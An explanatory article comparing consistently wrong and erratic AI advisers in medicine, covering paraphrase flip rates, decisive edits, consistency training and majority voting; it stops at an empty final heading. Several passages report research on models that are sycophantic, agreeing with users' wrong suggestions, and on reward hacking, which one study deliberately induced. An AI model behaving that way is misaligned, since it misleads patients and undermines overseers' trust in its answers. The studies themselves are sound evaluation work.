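# Consistently wrong or accurate but inconsistent: which failure is worse in high-stakes AI advice?

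## What are the two failure profiles?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical and legal questions for much of the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite survey evidence that by 2024 one in six American adults was consulting a chatbot about health at least once a month. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer however a person words the question, or it can be right more often on average but change its answer with the wording. Some methods of making answers more consistent also make them less accurate, or less responsive to facts that should change them, so someone has to decide which fault is more acceptable.

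Suppose a patient types, "I've had a headache since this morning, do I need a doctor?" and a chatbot replies that it can wait. Her husband types, "Does my wife need a doctor for a headache that began this morning?" and the chatbot says to go to hospital. It has failed by changing its answer when her symptoms were the same. She then adds that the pain arrived within seconds and is the worst of her life. Those are warning signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, so the right answer is now emergency care. The chatbot could fail in a second way by still telling her to wait.

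Something close to this happened in a study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios, most with a chatbot's help. Two participants given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, sent very similar messages to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. But only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model may have reacted to that fact or to the phrasing, and telling these apart requires some definitions.

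### Paraphrases, decisive edits and what to count

A *paraphrase* rewords a question without changing the correct answer. A *decisive edit* is a change to the facts in a question that changes the correct answer. The amount of text changed doesn't matter for either definition. Changing one digit in a blood test result can be a decisive edit, and rewriting an entire message can be a paraphrase.

Researchers check for paraphrase in different ways. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a rewording if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes each patient's underlying case from the way it is presented. The researchers rewrote the presentations in another tone or with another gender, then repeated their analysis on only those cases where the physicians'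 majority recommendation had stayed the same. They concede that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove two texts clinically equivalent. For example, a rewrite might turn a mild fever into a high one without changing the recommendation to see a doctor. If a system then changed its advice, the test would count this as a response to wording, even though the system had reacted, sensibly or not, to a changed fact.

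Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use a stricter standard for rewordings. Both texts must ask for exactly the same information, and a second program must find that each implies the other. This standard is easier to enforce for the general-knowledge and mathematics questions they used than for a patient's rambling account of a bad night.

Three measures follow from the two definitions. *Accuracy* is the share of correct answers across all cases and wordings. *Flip rate* is the share of cases in which at least one paraphrase gets a different answer. *Responsiveness* is the share of decisive edits after which the system changes its answer in the right direction. A *stable error* is a wrong answer that the system gives under every tested wording of a case.

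Flip rate is a harsh measure because a question counts as a full flip even if only one paraphrase in four gets a different answer from the original wording (*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Adding more wordings can raise the rate but never lower it, so flip rates from tests with different numbers of wordings are not directly comparable. Other choices in the definition seem to matter less. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about medical images, compares every paraphrase with one original wording. Comparing all the wordings with one another instead, on 500 questions, did not change the ranking of the systems.

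The difficult part of measuring responsiveness is determining whether advice changes in the right direction. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, altered facts in cancer patients' records and wrote down, before running any model, how the treatment advice should change. If a breast tumour changes from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, for example, drugs that target the HER2 protein should disappear from the recommendations. A system that keeps those drugs scores zero, even if it reshuffles the rest of its list. It is also hard to make coherent edits that clearly call for different advice. Turk used automatic find-and-replace, which can change a fact in one part of a chart while other parts still imply the old one. Medical professionals reviewed 100 of the edited records and flagged 37 as medically incoherent. A system that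 refuses to act on a self-contradictory chart may be behaving well and still score zero.

### Advisers A and B

In this invented example, a clinic tests two advisers on 100 types of case. Every question has two possible answers, "go to hospital now" and "this can wait". The clinic puts each case type to each adviser in ten wordings, so each adviser gives 1,000 answers. Adviser A is right on all ten wordings of 84 case types and wrong on all ten wordings of the other 16. Adviser B is right on all ten wordings of 50 case types and on eight of the ten wordings of the other 50. The clinic then tries 25 decisive edits on separate material. A changes its answer correctly in 10 of them and B in 20.

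| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 90% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 50% |
| Responsiveness | 40% | 80% |
| Case types with a stable error | 16 | 0 |
| Case types right in every wording | 84 | 50 |
| Case types right in at least one wording | 84 | 100 |

A has the *consistently wrong profile*. Its flip rate is low, and most of its errors are stable errors. Despite the name, A is right 84% of the time; "consistently" describes how it answers the cases it gets wrong. B has the *erratic profile*. Its average accuracy is higher, but its answers to the same case vary with the wording.

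The last two rows of the table follow a distinction drawn by Faghih and colleagues. A model's reliable capability is what it gets right under every wording, and its maximum capability is what it gets right under at least one. A has the higher reliable capability, 84 to 50, but B gets every case type right under at least one wording. Average accuracy falls between the two measures, and a buyer who looks only at the average won't learn that half of B's case types contain a wording that gets the wrong answer.

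None of the three measures determines the others. A flip rate of zero shows only that an adviser sticks to its answers, and A's would still be zero if it were wrong about all 100 case types. An accuracy of 90% is compatible with any flip rate from zero to 100%, because the 100 wrong answers among 1,000 could be every answer for ten case types or one answer for each of the 100. In a real example from *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a system that reads chest X-rays flipped on 74% of its predictions and was still right 78.7% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

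Responsiveness is even more separate from the other measures, because a set of paraphrases contains no decisive edits. An adviser that sent every patient to hospital would have a flip rate of zero and a responsiveness of zero, and its accuracy would be the share of patients who needed to go. The measures constrain one another only at the extremes, as when an adviser that is right every time, under every wording, must have a flip rate of zero.

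Romanou and colleagues offer a way to locate the errors more exactly. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of all the scores then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between cases + average variance within cases

The variance between cases reflects how hard some cases are for the system regardless of wording, and the variance within cases reflects the effect of wording. A's total variance is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.134, and all of it lies between cases. B's total is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Half of B's case types have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 across their wordings and the other half have none, so the average within cases is 0.08, which leaves 0.01 between them. Wording therefore accounts for 89% of the variation in B's results and none of the variation in A's. This percentage doesn't measure how often a system is wrong, and B makes fewer errors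 than A (10% compared with 16%) even though its percentage is much higher.

The example also shows that testing only a few wordings can make an erratic system look more consistent than it is. A clinic that tried two of the ten wordings, picked at random, would on average see B change its answer on about 18% of case types. With five wordings it would see this on about 39%, and with all ten on 50%. A's results would be the same however many wordings the clinic tried.

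### Why a fixed seed does not help

B's answers change when the wording changes. Many people know a different kind of variation, where a chatbot gives different answers to the same message sent twice.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. The random seed is the number used to start the random picks, so the same seed with the same probabilities gives the same result.

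If the answer to the patient with the headache depends entirely on one token, either "wait" or "hospital", her wording might give "wait" a probability of 70% while her husband's gives it 40%. If she sends her message ten times, she will see "wait" about seven times and "hospital" about three. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0 removes this sampling variation. But at temperature 0, she gets "wait" every time and he gets "hospital" every time, so their disagreement is perfectly repeatable. The seed only controls the draw from the probabilities, which the wording sets, so no choice of seed can make the two sets of probabilities the same.

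Researchers can therefore measure the two kinds of variation separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes testing a model on a single wording under ten different seeds, then on 30 wordings at temperature 0. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times unchanged and also in five paraphrases, and they call stability across the repeats consistency and stability across the paraphrases robustness. If a study runs each wording only once and samples with some randomness, it can't separate the two kinds of variation. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own figures and treat the share they attribute to wording as an upper bound.

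Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that a model will give identical answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". They differed because servers process many users' requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a different order can change how the results are rounded. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Few users can arrange that, and Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do not let the user set the temperature. A and B each always give the same answer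 to the same wording, so all of B's variation comes from changes in wording.

### Two meanings of "consistently wrong"

People use "consistently wrong" for two faults that call for different tests. One is a stable error, a fixed false answer to a single case. Flouro and Chadwick (2026) give a near-example in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*. They asked a small language model to name the largest planet, using ten different wordings, and got a range of answers that included Jupiter. After they compressed the model, six of the ten wordings produced "the largest planet is the sun". The compressed model answered far more consistently, but its most common answer was wrong. A tester who knows the right answer can catch this fault with one case.

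The other fault is giving the same answer to cases that differ. Turk imagines a system that proposes FOLFIRINOX, a chemotherapy combination, for every patient with pancreatic cancer, regardless of previous treatment. The proposal is right for some of those patients, and a reviewer who saw only their files would find no error. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports something similar in systems that read chest X-rays. The models with the lowest flip rates had the largest share of answers that were accurate, confident and consistent but stayed the same when the researchers removed the X-ray, which means those answers didn't depend on the image. To detect this fault, a reviewer needs at least two cases with different right answers, or one case edited so that its right answer changes.

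Stable errors and low responsiveness overlap, but they are different faults. An adviser that gives everybody the same answer will make a stable error in each case the answer does not fit. But an adviser can also be consistently wrong about one drug interaction and follow the facts everywhere else. Adviser A has both faults. It makes 16 stable errors, and its responsiveness of 40% suggests that it often gives the same answer to patients who need different ones.

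### When the comparison is hard

A system can be more stable without being less accurate. One that is both more stable and more correct is simply better, at least if it follows decisive edits as well and its remaining errors are no more serious. In the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate and more stable under paraphrase, and that reasoning at length before answering improved both. A hospital choosing between a large and a small model from that family would not have to trade accuracy for stability.

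The comparison is hard only when the steadier system is less accurate or less responsive, as is the case for some real pairs. In the triage tests of Gourabathina and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was the most accurate on the original texts and the medical model MedGemma-27B was the least, yet MedGemma lost much less accuracy when the patient's tone changed. This is only partial evidence that MedGemma is steadier, because a small fall in accuracy can hide many changed answers that cancel out. There is no such doubt about A and B, since A is perfectly steady, while B is more often right and twice as likely to change its answer when the facts require it.

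## How can making answers more stable make them worse?

Adviser B, from the clinic example, gets half of its case types wrong under some wording. To fix this, a developer might retrain B, rewrite the questions before they reach it, or pool several of its answers. These are *stabilising interventions*, methods meant to lower the flip rate. But the flip rate also falls when an adviser starts giving the same wrong answer under every wording, or when it stops using a fact that used to affect its answer. A developer who checks only the flip rate could make an erratic adviser consistently wrong and mistake the change for an improvement.

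### How a consistency loss works

Developers train a model by choosing a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and running software that adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower it. A consistency loss measures how much the model's outputs disagree on two versions of the same input. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a general form of this loss that covers many kinds of input pairs, such as paraphrases or different answer formats, and many ways to measure the distance between outputs.

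Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan, at the University of New Haven, use one such loss in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, for yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "yes" for the original question, and q the probability it gives to "yes" for a paraphrase. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

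KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q usually gives a different number, so the symmetric version averages the two, and neither wording serves as the standard for the other:

loss = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

With only two possible answers, this simplifies to

loss = ½ (p − q)(m − m′)

where m is the log-odds of "yes" for the original, ln(p/(1 − p)), and m′ is the same quantity for the paraphrase.

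The couple with the headache got "wait" probabilities of 70% and 40% from their two wordings. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41, so the loss is ½ × 0.30 × 1.25, or about 0.19. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so the loss falls to zero if training moves both probabilities to the same value, whether that is 70%, 40%, 1% or 99%.

A constant answer therefore minimises the loss. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 99% for every question and every patient, then p equals q in every pair and the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Even a model that reads every X-ray perfectly, whatever the wording, can't get a lower loss.

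The constant answer is also easy to learn. To treat the couple's two messages alike, the model would have to learn which differences in wording don't matter. It could instead add a fixed amount to the log-odds of "wait" for every question. If it adds 4, the couple's probabilities become 99.2% and 97.3%, and the loss drops from 0.19 to 0.01. The gap in log-odds between the two messages stays the same, so the model is just as sensitive to wording, but it now favours "wait" so heavily that the wording barely changes the probabilities.

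Sadanandan and Behzadan ran into this collapse when they trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google that takes text and images, on the consistency loss alone. During the first pass through the training data, the model began to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance.

### Fewer flips, less use of the X-ray

Any accuracy test would expose a model that says "Yes" to everything. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan looked for a milder form of this failure that an accuracy test could miss. They checked whether the model gave the same answer to a question and all its paraphrases, and whether its answer changed when they removed the X-ray. The two checks sort every case into one of four groups.

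| | Answer changes without the X-ray | Answer stays the same without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Answer varies with wording | Fragile | Worst |

They tested MedGemma-4B as released and two versions that they had retrained with the symmetric KL penalty. The retraining used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The "targeted" version has new weights in five of the model's 34 layers, and the "full" version has them in all 34. They also tested the radiology model LLaVA-Rad before and after consistency training. The questions came from two collections of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR supplied 98 questions, with answers split about evenly between "yes" and "no". The Spanish collection PadChest supplied 861, and the answer to 81% of those was "yes".

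| MedGemma-4B | As released | Targeted | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% | 20.4% | 4.1% |
| "Dangerous" cases, MIMIC-CXR | 25.5% | 58.2% | 78.6% |
| Flip rate, PadChest | 81.7% | 43.6% | 23.8% |
| "Dangerous" cases, PadChest | 9.1% | 53.8% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy, PadChest | 42.3% | 71.7% | 41.5% |

On both collections, each step towards stability put more cases in the "Dangerous" group. Accuracy, which the study breaks down only for PadChest, rose by 29 points with targeted training but fell back with full training.

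"Dangerous" is a strong word for what this test detects, because the test counts a case as not reliant on the image whenever the answers with and without the image agree, which can happen by coincidence. Suppose a model reads X-rays flawlessly and always answers "yes" when it has no X-ray. If the correct answer is "yes" in 81% of cases, its two answers would agree 81% of the time. The test would then label 81% of its cases "Dangerous", even though the model used every image and made no errors. Sadanandan and Behzadan accept that their measure gives only an upper bound on how often a model relies on the text.

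PadChest has a worse problem, which is that the wording of its questions seems to give the answers away. When a yes-or-no answer is wrong and removing the image changes it, the new answer must be right. The study's own counts therefore imply that the released MedGemma would have been right on about 98% of the PadChest questions without the image, compared with 42% with it. Even in the "Ideal" group, only 6% of the released model's answers were correct. A model gains by ignoring the X-ray on questions like these, so the PadChest figures can't show that ignoring it does harm. That gain probably also explains why accuracy rose with targeted training. Full training seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer from the wording alone as well, because the same calculation gives the full version only about 62% without the image.

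A case has to be consistent to count as "Dangerous", so reducing flips can increase the number of "Dangerous" cases even if the model uses the image exactly as much as before. On MIMIC-CXR, the "Dangerous" group grew from 25 cases to 77, while the "Worst" group shrank from 29 to 2. About half of the growth could therefore come from cases where the image already made no difference and the model just stopped flipping.

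The other half holds despite this objection. The share of all MIMIC-CXR cases in which removing the X-ray left the answer unchanged, with or without flips, goes from 55% to 65% to 81%. Because the labels are balanced, a model that read every X-ray correctly and gave one fixed answer when the X-ray was missing would keep its answer about 50% of the time. That share could be higher if the default answer varied sensibly with the question, and with 98 questions each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, but either would be hard-pressed to explain a rise of 25 points.

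The researchers also replaced each X-ray with five others chosen at random. Another patient's X-ray will often call for a different answer, so this comes closer to a decisive edit than removing the image does. Between 78% and 97% of "Dangerous" cases kept their answer, compared with 26% to 77% of "Ideal" ones. The innocent explanation also fails for the full version on PadChest. A flawless reader with a "yes" default would have no "Dangerous" cases among the questions whose answer is "no", but in the full version all of those cases were "Dangerous".

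The study supports the claim that consistency training can make a model depend less on the patient's X-ray, but not that it always will. LLaVA-Rad is a counterexample, because on MIMIC-CXR the training lowered both its flip rate (from 31% to 22%) and its share of "Dangerous" cases (from 65% to 56%).

### Adding the right answer to the loss

The obvious remedy for a loss that omits the right answer is to put it in. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this after their model collapsed:

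combined loss = consistency loss + λ × accuracy loss

The accuracy loss is −ln(probability of the right answer to the original) − ln(probability of the right answer to the paraphrase), and its weight, λ, was fixed at 1. With this term, a model that says "yes" with 99% probability to everything has an accuracy loss of −2 ln(0.01), or about 9.2, for every patient whose right answer is "no". The couple's disagreement added only 0.19 to the loss, so answering "yes" to everything is no longer an easy way to reduce it.

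They trained MedGemma on 500 pairs of questions and tested it on 158 others from MIMIC-CXR. The flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a net loss of three correct answers. A loss that small could easily be chance, but 158 questions are too few to rule out a real loss of several points. On a balanced set of 250 PadChest questions, none of them used in training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

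This is much better than collapse, but the combined loss needs a known answer for every training question, and developers like consistency training partly because it needs no answer key. The evaluation also measured flips, log-odds and accuracy, but did not test the model with the X-ray removed. If the wording of a question hints at its answer, an accuracy term will reward a model for using the hint.

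An experiment in *PSF-Med*, by the same two researchers, offers some reassurance on that point. They found an internal feature of MedGemma that helps to cause flips and set it to zero for every question. The flip rate on MIMIC-CXR fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The model's answers also matched its own image-free answers less often (63.1%, down from 66.4%) and changed slightly more often when the researchers swapped the X-ray. So a model can become more consistent while using the image a little more. But the feature is active for questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of pneumothorax?" and inactive for "Can you rule out pneumothorax?", which need opposite answers. Switching it off could make the model worse at a distinction that a doctor needs.

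### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Developers also use consistency training against sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. A remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" contains no evidence, so in principle the answer should be the same with and without it. This aim is narrower than ignoring wording in general, and results on irrelevant cues of this kind don't establish whether a model would start to ignore relevant evidence, such as a blood test.

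In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's response to each plain question, then trained the model to give the same response when the user also suggested a wrong answer. A model can't minimise this training loss by saying "B" to everything, because it would fail to reproduce its recorded answers. But if a recorded answer was wrong, the training teaches the model to repeat the error whether or not the user offers an opinion.

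The models lost little or no capability. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions on which the model resisted the wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 81.4% to 82.3%. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, resistance rose from 86.0% to 89.2% and accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. A second method, which matches the model's internal activations instead of its words, raised Gemini's resistance only to 86.7% and lowered its exam accuracy by 2.5 points. Irpan and colleagues warn that models may learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive.

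Other models' scores fell far more. When Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) applied the recorded-response method to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, its scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions dropped by 15 to 35 points. They propose a different procedure, in which the model writes its own response to the question that contains the opinion, and a frozen copy of the model, which sees only the plain question, scores that response token by token. Averaged over three models, this procedure cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the recorded-response method cut it to 11.2%. With the new procedure, gpt-oss-20b stayed within about seven points of its original scores.

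These figures don't show what happens when the user is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four methods of consistency training. On questions the models got wrong unaided, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the correct suggestions lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can minimise the training loss in all four methods by ignoring the suggestion. They also tried training targets that took account of whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the effect of the training without making it selective.

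It is debatable how much of a loss this is. A model is right to ignore a patient's bare guess, but a consultant's guess may be better than the model's own answer, and sometimes the user brings evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that interventions meant to stop models from giving in to unsupported pressure often also make them less likely to revise an answer in response to real evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between how often models defer to the user and how often they update on new information in the prompt more generally, measured across open-weight models and several remedies for sycophancy.

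Consistency training can make sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani deliberately gave models one of several faults, then applied seven consistency methods. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. The activation-matching method cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19 points. Across all the methods, only a quarter of 174 runs reduced sycophancy.

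Africa and Mani suggest the difference depends on how stable each fault was at the start. Reward hacking took many forms, while the sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of agreement and praise. They give a similar explanation for why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues. Irpan's models mostly behaved well on the plain questions, so training spread good behaviour, whereas their own models were often sycophantic on the plain questions too. In versions of Llama that had already had ordinary safety and instruction training, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero.

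### Voting over several wordings

A developer can also leave the model alone and ask it the same thing in several wordings, then return the most common answer. If each of three wordings independently has a probability p of getting the right answer, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If the answers are independent, taking a majority vote across three wordings raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% (0.512 + 0.384) on a case that the model gets right 80% of the time. On a case that it gets right 40% of the time, the vote lowers accuracy to 35.2% (0.064 + 0.288). The break-even point is 50%, and adding more wordings widens the gap between the two cases.

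| Right answers with one wording | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

Answers become more stable in both cases. Suppose two people bring the same case in their own words, and the system takes a fresh vote over three wordings for each of them. In the 80% case, the chance that they get the same answer rises from 68% to 81%. In the 40% case, it rises from 52% to 54%, but they increasingly agree on the wrong answer. With enough wordings, the system gets the 40% case wrong almost every time, where it used to get it right two times in five.

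Adviser A gains nothing from voting, because its answers never vary. Voting raises Adviser B's accuracy on its 50 unstable case types from 80% to 89.6%, and its overall accuracy from 90% to 94.8%. If the clinic puts all ten wordings to B each time, the right answer wins every vote by eight to two, and B makes no errors. But voting helps B because, in this invented example, B is usually right where it is unstable. An adviser that was right on only four of the ten wordings would lose all 50 of those votes.

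Real wordings are also not independent. If software generates three rewordings in the same clinical tone, and that tone misleads the model, the model will probably get all three wrong and the vote will add little. A careless rewording might also drop the one fact that matters, such as the headache having come on within seconds.

An easier intervention is to rewrite every question into one standard form before the model sees it. Sadanandan and Behzadan use this as a baseline in *PSF-Med*, with the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" If every wording becomes the same text, and the model always answers the same text in the same way, the flip rate is zero. But the model is no more likely to be right. If the clinic did this with B, choosing one of the ten wordings at random as the standard form for each case type, B would on average be right on 40 of its 50 unstable case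 types and wrong on 10. Its accuracy would still be 90%, but it would have ten stable errors where it used to have none.

### Where the trade comes from

The idea that a model can be too stable comes from research on image recognition. Researchers had worried for years about changes too small for a person to notice that still altered a model's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described the opposite failure. They built images with completely different content that produced the same output probabilities in networks trained to recognise objects. They distinguish "nuisance" changes, which leave the true label alone, from "semantic" changes, which alter it. In text, paraphrases are nuisance changes and decisive edits are semantic ones. They attributed the failure to ordinary training, which rewards a model for finding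 enough evidence to get the label right but not for taking the rest into account.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that making a model more consistent can make it consistently wrong. A common defence trains a model to keep its answer under any change smaller than some limit. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, while much larger changes leave other digits readable. If the limit is low, larger harmless changes can still flip the model's answer, but if it is high, the model will also ignore changes that turn one digit into another.

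Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images of digits, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). They then made changes within that limit to alter which digit people saw. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images changed by an automated procedure, but on only 12% of those changed by hand, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. It was wrong because it kept its original answer, as guaranteed, when the digit people saw had changed.

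The same thing can happen with text if a developer assumes that similar wording means similar meaning. A model trained to ignore small edits could still change its answer if someone rewrote the whole headache message in formal English, and it could miss the bleed if "began this morning" became "began within seconds".

A perfect measure of similarity might solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that it would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place cases with the same answer closer together than cases with different answers, so anyone could answer a new case by copying the answer to the nearest solved one. Deciding exactly which changes are harmless is therefore as hard as the original task.

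Despite this result, a model can in principle avoid both failures if every change in the training set preserves the right answer. A developer can get close to that by checking paraphrases carefully. The training also needs some signal about what is correct, because even with clean paraphrases, a model can minimise a pure consistency loss by giving the same answer to every question. Gupta and colleagues cite an example from work on cues, where researchers made the suggested answer correct half the time and rewarded the model only for being right. The resulting models resisted bad suggestions and still performed well when the suggestion was correct.

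Stability can also be a by-product of competence. *Beyond Compression* (2026) follows models through several stages of training in mathematics and tests each problem in three wordings, with 16 attempts at each. For Qwen3-4B, the share of problems the model could solve in at least one wording rose from 53% to 75% to 89%. The share it could solve in all three rose faster, from 26% to 58% to 84%. At the start, the model failed on another wording of half the problems it could solve, and by the end this was true of only 6%. A second model, DSMath-7B, improved on both measures during fine-tuning, then stalled at about 45% and 20% during reinforcement learning.

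## How often do current systems fail in each way?

Most studies measure only one of the two failures. Some researchers reword questions and report how often the answers flip, while others edit the facts and report how often the answers fail to change as they should. The two kinds of study use different cases and usually different models, so their rates are only loosely comparable. The results also go out of date quickly, and newer models have already replaced many of those tested. The most recent results, from August 2026, cover the flagship models of that time.

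### Rewording the question

*PSF-Med* pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam with 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the paraphrases and kept only those it classified as having the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. A second model gave the same classification for 91.6% of a sample of 500 pairs. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested nine systems and found that, depending on the system, between 3% and 37% of paraphrases of the questions about US X-rays reversed the system's answer.

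Flip rates depended on the kind of rewording. *PSF-Med* reports rates of 6–8% when a synonym replaced a medical term, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", and 25–35% when "Is there X?" became something like "Is there any sign of X?" Some flips of the second kind may be sensible, since a radiologist could see a possible sign of a disease without being willing to say the disease is there.

The saillab leaderboard for the benchmark, last updated on 16 August 2026, includes newer models and gives the share of question-and-paraphrase pairs that get different answers. On the 500 hardest questions from each of the three collections, that share was 5.7% for Kimi K3, 5.9% for GPT-5-mini, 8.4% for Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode off, 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A separate table covers six medical models on the full set of yes-or-no questions, with average shares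 from 9.5% for MedGemma-27B to 33.7% for RadFM. The two tables use different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the general models are more consistent than the medical ones. GPT-5-mini may have an advantage because the test uses only paraphrases that it judged equivalent to the original questions.

Counting pairs gives lower numbers than the flip rate, which counts cases. The hard questions have about four paraphrases each, so if 10% of pairs flip, the flip rate could range from about 10% when the flips cluster in a few questions to about 40% when they are spread out.

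The lowest flip rates on the leaderboard are the least reassuring. LLaVA-Rad flipped on 0.8% of the Spanish pairs and MedGemma-1.5-4B on 0.8% of the Vietnamese pairs, but each had answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. The leaderboard flags these results and leaves them out of the averages. It doesn't list accuracy, though, so a less extreme version of the same problem would look like good performance. An earlier result in *PSF-Med* shows how misleading a flip rate could be without accuracy. On 500 hard questions from the Spanish collection, GPT-5-mini flipped on 8.7% of paraphrases but was right only 5.6% of the time, so more than half of those questions must have been stable errors, at least according to the answer key. A score so far below chance suggests that something is also wrong with the questions or the key, and the Spanish collection also produced odd results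 in the X-ray experiments described earlier.

A low flip rate can also mean that a model makes little use of the image. On 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%), but 85% of its answers stayed the same when researchers substituted a blank image, compared with 66% for the smaller model. CheXagent didn't fit this pattern. It flipped most often (28.1%) but still kept 71% of its answers with the blank image, so a model can be inconsistent and also make little use of the image.

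In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in pathology, asking four systems multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the system, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. That is possible if about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, or if one wrong option replaces another.

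SlideChat, a pathology model, was the steadiest of the four. In a separate test on 1,227 questions, it was right 74.8% of the time with the slide and 74.4% without it. The general model it was built from scored 43.5% without the slide, so SlideChat had apparently learned from its training data which answers tend to be right. In a decisive edit, Zhang and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "none of the above". SlideChat's accuracy fell below 40.7%, the score for always choosing the most common letter.

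Outside medicine, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on general knowledge and mathematics questions. Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five points, but on some tests almost half of the questions got conflicting grades depending on the wording. On one test, a majority vote over the wordings was exactly as accurate as the original wording for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, even though the two differed on 23% of the questions.

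Their results also show that a model can be stable in a harmless way, by declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.1 was right 38% of the time and gave conflicting results on 30% of questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting results on only 4%, but it was right less than 1% of the time because it declined to answer almost everything. A clinic might well prefer an adviser that declines to one that guesses, but it can't tell which it has from the flip rate alone.

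### Changing the facts

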